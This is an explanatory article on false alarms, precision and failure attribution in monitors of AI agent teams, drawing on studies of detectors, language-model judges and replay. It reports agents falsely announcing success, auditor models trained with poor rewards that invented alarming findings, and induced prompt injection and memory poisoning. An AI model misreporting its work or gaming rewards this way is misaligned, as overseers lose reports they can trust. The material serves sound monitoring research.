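# False alarms and severity weighting in the monitoring of AI agent teams

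## What a monitor of an agent team reports, and the ways it can be wrong

An agent team, also called a multi-agent system, is a group of AI agents that share a task and exchange messages or work products. A monitor is any process that watches the team's messages, actions or results and reports suspected failures. Each report is called a detection, or alarm, and it is a false alarm if no failure has occurred. A miss is a failure that the monitor doesn't report.

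### Agent teams

A current AI agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with software that lets it use tools, keep a memory and send messages. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues define agents roughly this way in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), written for organisations that run several such agents under one management. Their main warning is that a team of safe agents is not necessarily safe. One agent's mistake can spread through the team. Messages between agents lose information, agents reinforce each other's errors, and agents built on similar models can all fail on the same input. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Risks and controls for multi agent systems report* (2026), extends the warning to agents run by different organisations, whose interactions can fail in ways that no single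 organisation's controls can address.

One example is the experimental team feature of Claude Code, a programming tool. Its documentation, Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, describes a lead that creates tasks and combines the results, and teammates that each work on their own part. The teammates are separate copies of the program that claim tasks from a shared list and write to each other's mailboxes, which are files on disk. A task that depends on another stays locked until a teammate marks the other one complete, so wrongly marking a task complete unlocks the tasks that depend on it.

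### The main kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor checks the final result by running the team's program against a set of tests or comparing the team's answer with a known one. Researchers often use this check as the ground truth for which failures are real. However, it requires a test or a correct answer, and it gives a verdict only after the run is over. The agents' own reports can't replace it because agents sometimes report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that announce success while the state of their environment shows failure. On tau2-bench, a benchmark in which a single agent does customer-service work, these false successes made up 3% of failures in telecom tasks and 45–48% in the domains where only the agent, not the customer, can operate the tools.

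Detectors of unusual behaviour work while the team is still running. They learn what normal work looks like from failure-free runs and score each new run by its distance from that. They don't need examples of failures, but a run they score as unusual may be perfectly good. They also tend to catch bad actions better than bad statements. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested one such detector on failures that other researchers had labelled. The detector caught about half of the cases in which an agent used more access than it should have, but 3.8% of the cases in which an agent gave inaccurate information.

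A language model can read the team's transcript and judge it. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that read team runs and decided after every step whether to let the run continue or raise an alarm. The runs covered mathematics, coding and open-ended research tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large general-purpose model, raised at least one alarm in 43.2% of the runs that contained no error. A much smaller model trained for the task did so in 2.4%. The smaller model had an advantage because its training runs came from the same collection as the test runs. The paper also used an outside benchmark, but that benchmark contains only failed runs, so it could not show whether the low false-alarm rate carries over to other teams.

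Teammates can also monitor one another. Anthropic suggests giving teammates rival explanations of a software fault to test, or making one of them the devil's advocate. Reid and colleagues describe the weakness of this arrangement, which is that agents that agree too readily produce a false consensus instead of an independent check. An apparent review may also be a formality. In Claude Code, a teammate sends its plan to the lead for approval, but the software approves it on arrival without the lead reading it. Users who want a firmer check can add a small program that runs whenever a teammate tries to mark a task complete and can block it from doing so.

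### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Any monitor either raises an alarm on a run or does not, and the run either fails or does not, which gives four possible outcomes: a true detection, a miss, a false alarm and a correct silence. For example, a team might do 1,000 runs, of which 100 fail, with a monitor that catches 80% of the failures and flags 10% of the sound runs.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
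|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 80 true detections | 20 misses | 100 |
| No failure | 90 false alarms | 810 correct silences | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all runs that contain a real failure, here 100 of 1,000 (10%). Recall is the share of real failures that the monitor detects, 80 of 100 (80%). The false-alarm rate is the share of failure-free runs that it flags, 90 of 900 (10%). Precision is the share of flagged runs that contain a real failure, 80 of 170 (47%).

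People easily confuse the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound runs that raise an alarm, with the share of alarms that are false. In the example the false-alarm rate is 10%, but there are so many sound runs that 90 of the 170 alarms, or 53%, are false. The person who receives the alarms doesn't see the sound runs that raised none. With the same monitor, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) drops further as failures become rarer.

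Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide here. The monitor in the example is right in 890 cases out of 1,000. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 900, even though it would catch nothing.

The false alarm rate also depends on what counts as one case. A judge that reads a run step by step gives a verdict at every step, and under the convention of Zhang and colleagues, a single unjustified alarm anywhere in a sound run makes the whole run a false alarm. Counting steps instead would give a much lower rate for the same judge. In the example above, each case is a whole run.

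Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also flags more sound runs, so a monitor's recall and false-alarm rate both depend on the threshold. To compare monitors without choosing one, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The AUROC equals the chance that the monitor scores a random failure above a random success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the false successes in tau2-bench, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that no language-model judge exceeded 0.65, while simple classifiers that weigh words by their rarity reached 0.83.

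A monitor can have a fairly high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* reports a test of its behaviour detector on 1,882 team runs from Zhang and colleagues' collection, 771 of which had failed. The AUROC was 0.745. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector caught 4.8% of the failures, about as many as flagging 5% of runs at random would catch. The AUROC covers all thresholds, including those at which a monitor flags half of the successful runs, and this detector's scores separated failures from successes only at those looser thresholds.

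### LumiMAS, a monitor at work

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, AAMAS, May 2026) describes a three-layer monitor for whole agent teams that combines a detector of unusual behaviour with language-model judges.

The logging layer records a run as a sequence of events: the application starts, an agent starts, the agent calls its language model or uses a tool, the agent finishes, and the application ends. Each event includes its text and figures such as its duration and number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Most platforms for agent teams supply this information, and Solomon and colleagues ran the system on two of them, CrewAI and LangGraph.

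The anomaly-detection layer uses autoencoders to turn the log into a score. Autoencoders are neural networks that compress their input into a short code and then rebuild the input from that code. Solomon and colleagues trained them only on failure-free runs, more than 2,000 for each application, so they rebuild ordinary runs well and unusual runs badly. The score is the rebuilding error. One autoencoder takes operational features of each agent's work, including its duration, token counts, tool failures and repeated actions. Another takes the text that the language models wrote, converted into numerical vectors that represent its meaning. A combined detector takes the compressed codes from both. Solomon and colleagues set the threshold at the value that gave the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on a separate set of runs.

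The explanation layer runs only after an alarm. A language-model agent reads the log and assigns the failure a type from a fixed list, which includes "benign", a verdict that cancels the alarm. Another agent then looks for the team member where the failure began.

In the tests, the researchers caused most of the failures themselves. They put malicious instructions into the user's request (direct prompt injection, in three variants), hid them in a web page that an agent would visit (indirect prompt injection), or planted false entries in the database that the agents consult (memory poisoning). They used two more applications to elicit hallucinations (invented statements) and biased answers. Each test set held 200 runs, half of them with a failure. Averaged over the seven scenarios, the combined detector had a recall of 76.8%, a false-alarm rate of 26.7% and a precision of 75.2%. The precision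 depends on half the runs containing a failure, a rate that few agent teams in actual use would match.

Individual results vary widely around the averages. The table compares the combined detector with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model used as a judge. Later models may well judge better.

| Failure | Combined detector: recall | Combined detector: false-alarm rate | GPT-4o judge: recall | GPT-4o judge: false-alarm rate |
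|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 64.6% | 11.6% | 21.2% | 6.4% |
| Bias | 65.4% | 32.6% | 92.6% | 11.2% |
| Direct prompt injection (mean of three) | 84.2% | 23.8% | 90.3% | 49.2% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 94.2% | 6.0% | 96.6% | 87.2% |
| Memory poisoning | 60.8% | 65.4% | 89.0% | 29.6% |

On memory poisoning, the combined detector flagged a larger share of clean runs than of poisoned ones, so an alarm was, if anything, slight evidence that the run was clean. Poisoned entries change what the agents write far more than how long they take or how many tools they use, and the detector that read only the text did better, with a recall of 71.2% and a false-alarm rate of 28.2%. The judge caught nearly every indirect injection, but it did so by flagging nearly everything. It was also slow, since even the fastest language-model method averaged 8.4 seconds per decision, compared with 0.06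 seconds for the combined detector.

The explanation layer removes many of the false alarms, but it also discards some real failures. In the longer version of the paper, Solomon and colleagues put the average reduction in false alarms at about 60% and call the loss of recall slight. The loss looks larger in their figures for the combined detector on CrewAI. Averaged over the seven scenarios, the false-alarm rate falls from about 28% to 10%, and recall falls from about 76% to 68%. For an attack meant to exhaust the team's resources, recall falls from 100% to 83%.

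The longer version also reports a small experiment in which Solomon and colleagues changed a trip-planning team. When they reworded one agent's description, the false-alarm rate rose only from 25% to 27%. When they gave the agents a new tool for checking the weather, it rose to 89%, because the new runs, though normal, no longer resembled the ones the detector was trained on. Retraining fixes this and takes little more than an hour on an ordinary processor, but someone has to know that it is needed.

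### Three questions about an alarm

Whoever receives an alarm has to decide whether the detection is real, how much it matters, and what to do about it, and each decision needs its own evidence.

Precision gives the probability that a detection is real, before anyone has looked at the log. In the example of the 1,000 runs, it is 47%. Precision doesn't measure importance, because a garbled heading and a payment to the wrong account each count as one failure. Importance depends on severity, the harm that the failure does if it is real. Reid and colleagues make the same distinction between a failure mode, which is a way a system can fail, and a risk, which includes both the probability of the failure and the severity of its consequences.

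The choice of response depends on whether the failure is real, how serious it is, and what intervening would achieve or damage. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* ties the need for detection to the stakes of an agent's actions, what its design enables it to do, and whether its actions can be undone. Pausing a bank transfer can be sensible even when the alarm is probably false, because a transfer is hard to reverse and a pause does little harm. If an agent has already sent a message, there may be nothing useful left to stop, even when the failure is real and serious. Halting or restarting a run that was about to succeed also does harm.

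## Why a flagged failure may not be a real failure

### Indirect signs of failure

Most monitors detect failures indirectly, by measuring something that tends to accompany them, such as odd wording, repeated actions or a long silence. An alarm's reliability depends on how closely these signs are tied to real failures. The behaviour detector that Sunny Dubey tested in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* measures how unfamiliar a run is by adding up its errors in predicting the agent's next step. Dubey fitted the detector on runs by a Qwen model, then used it on a Llama model with the same tasks and tools. It flagged 75% of the Llama model's failure-free runs, and its AUROC was 0.527, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. When Dubey refitted it on the Llama model's own runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885.

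A long run is another indirect sign of failure. *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) ran 400 conversations, each capped at 30 turns, in which two copies of GPT-4o with different information, tools or roles tried to solve a puzzle together. Of the conversations unfinished at turn 12, 37% went on to succeed, so an alarm at turn 12 would be false 37% of the time. At turn 20 the figure is 19%. Length alarms also flag successful runs of tasks that take many turns. In one of the four puzzles, an agent guides its partner past obstacles on a map, and the successful pairs needed 20 turns on average. An alarm at turn 12 would flag almost all of them.

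### Errors that do not become failures

Dependability engineering, the study of how computer systems go wrong, distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect, such as an ambiguous instruction to an agent. It may lie dormant, but when it takes effect it produces an error, which is an incorrect state inside the system, such as a wrong figure in the team's notes. A failure happens only when the system delivers a wrong result to its user. If a teammate corrects the figure, or nobody uses it, the error never becomes a failure. A monitor that reads messages and actions can therefore detect a real error and wrongly report it as a failure.

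In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, to check 1,828 runs from nine combinations of agent team and benchmark for local errors that did not settle the outcome on their own. The model flagged at least one in 140 of the 258 successful runs (54.3%) and in 1,181 of the 1,570 failed runs (75.2%). If a monitor raised an alarm on every run with such an error, 89% of its alarms would be on failed runs, but 86% of all the runs failed, so picking runs at random would do nearly as well. A real monitor might do better because it would also flag the errors that did settle the outcome, which this count leaves out.

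The successful runs contained 225 of these errors. The agent that made the error corrected it in 34 cases and worked around it in 23. The orchestrator, the agent that manages the team, redirected the work in 36 cases, and another teammate repaired the error in only 4. A further 77 errors were trivial, such as duplicate work or an action with no effect. Nobody repaired the remaining 51, but the runs still succeeded. The flags were mostly sound. Two people independently reviewed 73 flags from the whole collection. Both accepted 64, and no flag was rejected by both.

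Some errors are much better evidence of failure than others. Hernandez and Wilson asked GPT-4o to list the mistakes in each of their 400 conversations, and a clustering program sorted the 1,621 mistakes into six patterns. The table shows four of these patterns. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the precision of an alarm that goes off whenever the pattern appears. Since 39.5% of all the conversations failed, an alarm with a precision below 39.5% would be less precise than flagging conversations at random.

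| Pattern | Share of failed conversations | Share of successful conversations | Precision as an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring feedback | 78.5% | 21.5% | 70% |
| Unclear communication | 62.7% | 42.1% | 49% |
| Faulty verification | 70.3% | 89.3% | 34% |
| Misreading the screen | 7.6% | 25.6% | 16% |

Faulty verification includes mistakes such as declaring a puzzle finished too early. It was more common in successes than in failures, possibly because successful pairs checked their work more often and so had more chances to check it badly. In a regression that controlled for the other patterns and the type of puzzle, faulty verification was associated with failure, though less strongly than ignored feedback was (coefficients of 0.16 and 0.34, respectively). Misreading the screen had no clear relation to the outcome. A report of faulty verification may therefore be useful alongside other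 signs but misleading on its own. The results come from one model on four puzzles, and GPT-4o judged whole conversations, so how a conversation ended may have influenced which mistakes GPT-4o listed.

### Disagreement about what counts as a failure

Where no test can settle the matter, people decide whether a detection is real, and they may disagree. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, ran into this problem when they built MAST, a widely used list of the ways in which agent teams fail. Annotators read records of more than 150 runs by five agent teams, without starting from a list of expected failures. They compared each problem with those already noted and continued until further runs revealed nothing new, which took each annotator over 20 hours. The resulting list has 14 failure modes in three categories: poor specification of the task or roles (41.8%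 of the failures found), breakdowns between agents (36.9%), and missing or faulty verification (21.3%).

To test the list, three annotators independently labelled the same five runs. Cemri and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely. Agreement was 0.24 at first. The annotators then rewrote, split, merged and deleted definitions until they agreed about those five runs. They reached 0.92 on five new runs and 0.84 on another five. On runs from two further agent teams, which had not been used to build the list, agreement was 0.79. In the first round, a detection that one expert confirmed could easily be a false alarm to another. Better definitions fixed most of this, but high agreement shows only that the annotators applied the same standard, and another standard might be just as reasonable.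 For example, MAST leaves out inefficiency. One team took ten rounds of conversation to fetch ten songs from a playlist when a single request would have been enough. A monitor that flags waste would report this run, but under MAST the waste alone is not a failure.

Cemri and colleagues also had o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, apply the list. Given the definitions alone, it had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.62 against the human labels. When they added examples of each failure mode, precision rose to 0.83, recall to 0.77, and kappa to 0.77. Even then, about one in six of its labels did not match the annotators'. This test used only the five runs of the last round, so the figures are rough.

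Agreement on other lists can be much lower. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), experts judged conversations between cooperating agents on criteria that included grounding, roughly whether the agents confirmed information before relying on it. Their agreement on grounding was 0.398 on Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure for larger groups of raters.

### Injected failures and natural ones

Natural failures are slow to collect and hard to label, so researchers often cause failures deliberately, such as by corrupting a tool's output or forcing an agent into a loop. Because they caused the failure, they know exactly when it began. Detectors can do well on these failures but badly on natural ones, which may look much like ordinary work.

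Dubey tested this in August 2026 on 30 single-agent runs with nothing injected, at a high temperature of 0.9 (temperature controls how random a model's output is). Eleven runs failed. In seven the agent stopped without answering, in three it made up a count, and in one it blended retrieved material into an unsupported answer. With their earlier calibration, the behaviour detectors caught one of the three made-up counts. They scored failures below successes more often than above them, with AUROCs between 0.31 and 0.42. After calibration on failure-free runs at the same temperature, the detector still flagged 36% of the sound runs. By contrast, the main detector had caught between 48% and 100% of injected loops, depending on the collection of runs.

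A check only a few lines long, which tests only whether the last step is empty or a bare tool call, caught all seven silent stops and raised no false alarms. These numbers are small, and the follow-up added few cases. Dubey had decided in advance to draw conclusions about invented figures only if at least ten cases turned up, and 55 further runs produced two.

The same problem affects comparisons between monitors. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined the team runs that Zhang and colleagues used for AgentForesight, some with injected errors and some with natural failures. A simple classifier that sees only one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 at finding the first faulty turn. It did better than GPT-4.1 on the injected errors and worse on the natural failures, so a different mix could have put either one ahead.

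### Slow teammates and dead ones

A teammate that has crashed and one that is waiting for a long computation look the same from outside, because neither sends messages. Computer scientists faced this problem in networks of ordinary programs long before language-model agents existed. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one program may crash, no deterministic method can guarantee that the others will reach a common decision.

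Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg responded in 1996 with the theory of unreliable failure detectors. They gave each program a detector that lists the others it suspects of having crashed, allowed the detector to be wrong and to change its mind, and asked how good it had to be. They described its quality by two properties:

- Completeness concerns misses. In the strong form, every working program eventually suspects every crashed program, and goes on suspecting it for good.
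- Accuracy concerns false alarms. In the strong form, nobody suspects a program before it crashes. In a much weaker form, called eventual weak accuracy, there is some working program that, after some point in time, no working program suspects.

A detector can easily be complete without being accurate, by always suspecting every program, or accurate without being complete, by never suspecting any. Chandra and Toueg showed that strong completeness and eventual weak accuracy together are enough for the programs to reach a common decision, as long as more than half of them keep working. The detector may therefore raise many false alarms if the method for reaching a decision can tolerate them.

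Such a detector usually uses a time limit. A lead agent might suspect a teammate after 30 seconds of silence, withdraw the suspicion if the teammate answers, and wait 60 seconds the next time. If delays have an upper limit, the waiting time eventually exceeds it and the false suspicions stop, although nobody can tell when that point has come. But longer waits mean the lead takes longer to notice a real crash. A fixed limit also works poorly for agents, whose working time can vary from seconds to hours depending on the task. The theory covers only programs that stop, so tests of this kind don't catch an agent that keeps answering promptly with wrong results.

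### Monitors that learn to invent findings

Language-model monitors sometimes report problems they have not found, and training can teach them to do so. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to audit other models. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. The auditor questioned a target model over many turns to find a hidden behaviour the researchers had planted in the target's instructions.

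The first two rewards failed. One depended on how concerning the audit results looked, and the other was a simple yes-or-no reward. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions they had not established, and some pressed their targets for confessions. Under the second reward, every target had something to hide, so nothing discouraged the auditor from always reporting a problem.

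Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target and reward the better one. They also added targets with no planted behaviour and found that these benign cases were necessary to keep false positives low. Benign cases made up half of the training for the best auditor, which scored 99.6% on avoiding false positives. On audit quality it scored 72.7, while Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, scored 68.0. The auditor examined one model at a time, and nobody has shown that the same training method works for monitors of agent teams.

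A monitor's instructions can create similar pressure. In their prompt to GPT-4o, Hernandez and Wilson asked for all mistakes and mentioned that successful conversations may contain some too. This may have raised the number of mistakes it reported in the successful ones.

### Real failures blamed on the wrong agent or step

A monitor can correctly flag a failed run but misidentify where the failure occurred. Cemri and colleagues describe a supervisor agent that told a phone agent to log in to an app with an email address. The phone agent looked up the documentation, which said the username was the phone number. It tried the email address anyway and reported only that the login details were incorrect. The supervisor did not ask for clarification, and the login attempts kept failing. The error message points to the supervisor's login details, but Cemri and colleagues class the failure as withheld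 information because the phone agent had found the correct username and did not share it.

Failure attribution is the search for the agent and step responsible for a failure. Researchers usually look for the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The Who&When benchmark (2025) made this a standard test, with 184 failed team runs in which people had marked the responsible agent and step. The best method in the original study identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%. The agent is easier to identify because one agent may act many times in a run, so a guess at the wrong step can still land on the right agent, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out.

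Results have improved since then, but methods still identify the agent responsible for a failure much more reliably than the exact step. In October 2026, *DeFA* tested three models that read the runs step by step. They found the right agent in 41–47% of cases and the exact step in 22–27%, and came within three steps in about 60%. Specialised methods have reached more than 75% accuracy for the agent. For the step, they have reached 29% in runs by hand-built teams and 52% in runs by automatically generated teams. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports better step accuracy than the methods it compares on both kinds of team, but finds that every method is markedly worse at identifying steps than agents. An alarm that names a step is therefore better evidence that something went wrong than that the named step is the place to repair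 it.

*CoLFA* (2026) notes that a wrong statement at one step doesn't show that the decisive error happened there, since the agent may have relied on what a teammate passed on. It may also be defensible to blame more than one step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that agents depend on each other too closely for one step to carry all the blame, and has several experts annotate every run. Sometimes no action is to blame. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) looked for the first change to a customer-service database that made the correct final state unreachable, and found no such change in most of the failures, because the agent had left something undone. Those runs came from a single agent, but a team can fail by omission too.

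Models that judge a failure afterwards also disagree about its causes, as three did in *MAESTRO* (2026) when given the same final answers and the same correct answers. *Verifying the Verifiers*, which covers software engineering, found that weaker judges were consistently biased towards blaming a defective task when the agent was at fault. Its best judge, GPT-5.2 Codex with the ability to run code, agreed with people at a kappa of 0.833, compared with 0.929 between people.

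Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone who only reads a finished transcript can see that an error came before a failure, but can't tell whether it caused the failure. They cite the ChainSWE experiment, in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from a clean copy, and 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier repairs. The inherited state accounted for 48% of the later failures, but someone reading the transcript might easily blame those failures on the later work.

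One remedy is to create failures with a known cause. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor to the original benchmark, contains 12,326 of them. According to *ReCast* (2026), it took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only the runs that then failed. This gives firm evidence of cause but brings back the problem of injected failures. *Auditing Failure Attribution* found cues in the benchmark that can reveal the faulty step, so a high score may partly measure skill at spotting insertions.

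### Ways to check a detection

The most direct check, when possible, is to test the result. Dubey wrote small programs that recalculate the total in an agent's answer from the data the agent received, and check that the agent made every tool call the task required. The programs caught 96% of the failures and raised no false alarms on 63 sound runs. On the same runs, the behaviour detector caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. Dubey had written the programs after looking at failures in that set, so a later set of 120 runs is a fairer test. There, the programs caught 93% of the failures and raised no false alarms on 64 sound runs.

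A weak test lets bad work through. In the study by Cemri and colleagues, one agent team wrote a chess program that accepted illegal moves but passed every review, because the reviewing agent checked little more than whether the code would compile. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) made 500 changes to software projects. Each change broke documented behaviour, but the project's existing tests still passed. A passed test is therefore a weak reason to dismiss an alarm, unless the test covers the behaviour the alarm is about.

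Human reviewers can judge what no test covers, but they work slowly and miss things. The team runs that Cemri and colleagues studied averaged more than 15,000 lines of text. Two reviewers who audited 45 runs for Huang and colleagues found 21 errors that the model had missed, but only five of these were found by both reviewers independently.

Replay tests whether a flagged step caused the failure. The researcher restores the team to its state just before the step, corrects the step, and lets the run continue. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses replay to check steps that a model has picked out from the record as possible causes. A success after the correction is weak evidence by itself, because a team may succeed on a second attempt anyway. Huang and colleagues therefore replayed runs with and without a correction, using 50 failed and 50 successful runs from each of seven combinations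 of team and benchmark.

| Team and benchmark | Failed runs rescued, nothing changed | Failed runs rescued, error corrected | Successful runs that succeeded again, nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathChat, MMLU | 1.0% | 42.0% | 100.0% |
| ChatDev, MMLU | 8.0% | 35.8% | 96.3% |
| MetaGPT, MMLU | 1.0% | 47.2% | 98.0% |
| MathChat, OlympiadBench | 28.0% | 51.0% | 82.0% |
| MathChat, GSMPlus | 42.1% | 49.4% | 89.3% |
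| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% | 36.7% |
| MrlX, BrowseComp-Plus | 9.5% | 5.8% | 40.2% |

Correcting the error clearly helped in the first four rows, which shows that an error may be worth repairing even if it did not decide the outcome on its own. On GSMPlus, a set of mathematics problems, 42.1% of the failed runs succeeded when replayed unchanged, so a single successful replay there would prove very little. In the last two rows, which involve long web research, most of the successful runs failed when the researchers replayed them unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, so its help may have rescued some runs more than removing the error did. *ReplayRCA* (2026) also points out that a correction that saves a run is an effective intervention, but the corrected step need not be the earliest cause of the failure.

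The restored state may also differ from the original in ways that ordinary checks don't detect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, restored them, and continued each run with a fixed program instead of a model. The restored data were identical to the original, but the continuations differed from the original run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. Five restored copies of each state matched one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. The saved state lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that too, every continuation matched the original run. The final outcome was the same in every case, and they did not measure how much such differences affect a run by a language model.

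Another approach, which takes fewer resources, is to give the monitor better evidence before it decides. Sun and colleagues built a tool that does this for coding agents. It divides a code base or session record into pieces linked to their source, groups the pieces that belong to one activity (in a session, the user's request, the agent's actions and its answer), and connects related activities. The monitor reads the result alongside the task's requirements. The tool does all the sorting with fixed rules, leaving only the judgement to the language model.

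In October 2026 they measured false alarms with and without this grounding in evidence. The monitors had to decide whether a case contained a decision that the user should know about, which is a broader category than failure. The cases were of three kinds: code that settles a point the requirements leave open, code that departs from the requirements, and real sessions between users and coding agents. Each kind had 50 cases that warranted a report and 50 that did not, so a single case changes a rate by two percentage points. The monitors were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

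| Monitor | Kind of case | Recall: without → with grounding | False-alarm rate: without → with grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Open requirement | 64% → 76% | 28% → 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Departure from requirements | 84% → 86% | 52% → 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Real session | 90% → 94% | 88% → 84% |
| Kimi K3 | Open requirement | 76% → 84% | 22% → 20% |
| Kimi K3 | Departure from requirements | 86% → 88% | 38% → 22% |
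| Kimi K3 | Real session | 50% → 58% | 40% → 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open requirement | 70% → 80% | 24% → 16% |
| GLM-5.3 | Departure from requirements | 72% → 76% | 24% → 12% |
| GLM-5.3 | Real session | 46% → 54% | 36% → 16% |

Grounding raised recall in all nine comparisons and lowered the false-alarm rate in eight. A higher flagging threshold could not have raised recall, so the monitors became better at telling cases that needed a report from those that did not. Several of the gains amount to only one or two cases. On real sessions, Luna still flagged 84% of the cases that needed no report, and its recall there was high mostly because it flagged nearly everything.

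Sun and colleagues also traced why monitors with grounding failed to identify or explain a decision in the main benchmark. The monitor had the relevant evidence in view in 69–81% of the failures in the two kinds of code-based case, and in all of the failures in the real sessions.

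## How many of the detected failures are real

### Precision and the base rate

The monitor in the 1,000-run example had a precision of 47%, but that figure depends on how often the team fails as well as on the monitor. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the exact relation. True detections make up a share of all runs equal to the recall times the base rate. False alarms make up a share equal to the false-alarm rate times the share of runs that are sound. Precision is the true detections divided by all the alarms:

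precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

In the example, the share of detected failures that are real is (0.80 × 0.10) / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.08 / 0.17, or 47%. In the table, recall stays at 80% and the false-alarm rate stays at 10% while failures become rarer.

| Runs that fail | True detections in 10,000 runs | False alarms in 10,000 runs | Precision |
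|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

At least nine runs in ten are sound in every row, so the number of false alarms hardly changes, but the number of true detections falls as failures become rarer. If a team improves and its monitor stays the same, a smaller share of the monitor's alarms will be real.

Even an alarm with a precision of 0.8% carries some information. By Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds of failure by the recall divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 8 for this monitor. If 1 run in 1,000 fails, an alarm raises the odds of failure from 1:999 to 8:999. The 1,007 flagged runs in the last row contain 8 of the 10 failures, so someone who reads only those runs finds nearly eight times as many failures per run as someone who picks runs at random. The reader of flagged runs still reads about 125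 sound runs for each failure.

Stefan Axelsson made the base-rate argument about computer security in 1999. Intrusion detectors search through huge numbers of log records, very few of which belong to an attack, and Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits a detector's usefulness. The same holds for the example monitor. When 1 run in 100 fails, raising the monitor's recall from 80% to 100% raises its precision only from 7.5% to 9.2%. Keeping recall at 80% and cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% raises precision to 45%. When 1 run in 1,000 fails, a monitor with 80% recall must flag no more than about one sound run in 1,250 for at least half of its alarms to be real.

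In the LumiMAS tests, half the runs contained a failure. By the same calculation, with the same average recall and false-alarm rate, the combined detector's precision would drop from 75% to about 24% if 1 run in 10 contained a failure, and to below 3% if 1 in 100 did.

The base rate also drops when a monitor judges smaller pieces of work. If 1 run in 10 fails because of a single bad step, and each run has 100 steps, then only 1 step in 1,000 is bad.

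### Many agents and many checks

Monitoring a team takes more checks than monitoring a single agent, and each check can raise a false alarm. Suppose a monitor checks each of five agents 20 times during a run, and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a sound run is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. It is 18% for a single agent and 98% for a team of twenty. To bring it down to 5% for the team of five, the false alarm rate per check would have to fall to about 1 in 2,000.

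Flagging the whole run whenever any step raises an alarm sharply lowers precision. Suppose that 1 run in 10 fails because of one bad step, and that the monitor catches 80% of bad steps and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. It then flags 93% of the failed runs, some of them only because of a false alarm on a different step, and 63% of the sound runs, so its precision is 14%. With only one check per run and the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would be 90%.

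Checks on the same run are rarely independent. An unusual request or an unfamiliar tool can set off a monitor repeatedly, as happened when Solomon and colleagues gave their trip-planning team a weather tool. Correlation concentrates false alarms in fewer runs without changing their average number, which is still one per sound run in the team of five. If all 100 checks on a run always gave the same result, only 1% of sound runs would raise a false alarm, and each of those would raise 100. Suppose instead that all the false alarms came from the 1 sound run in 10 with an unusual request or unfamiliar tool, and that each check on those runs had a 10% chance of an alarm. About 10% of sound runs would be flagged, with an average of ten alarms each.

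Ten alarms on one run are much stronger evidence than one only if they could have been wrong independently. In the earlier example, 1 run in 100 fails and an alarm from the monitor has a 7.5% chance of being real. An alarm from a second, equally good monitor with independent errors multiplies the odds by 8 again, which raises the chance to 39%. If the second monitor always gives the same verdict as the first, the chance stays at 7.5%. Two judges built on the same language model probably fall somewhere between these cases.

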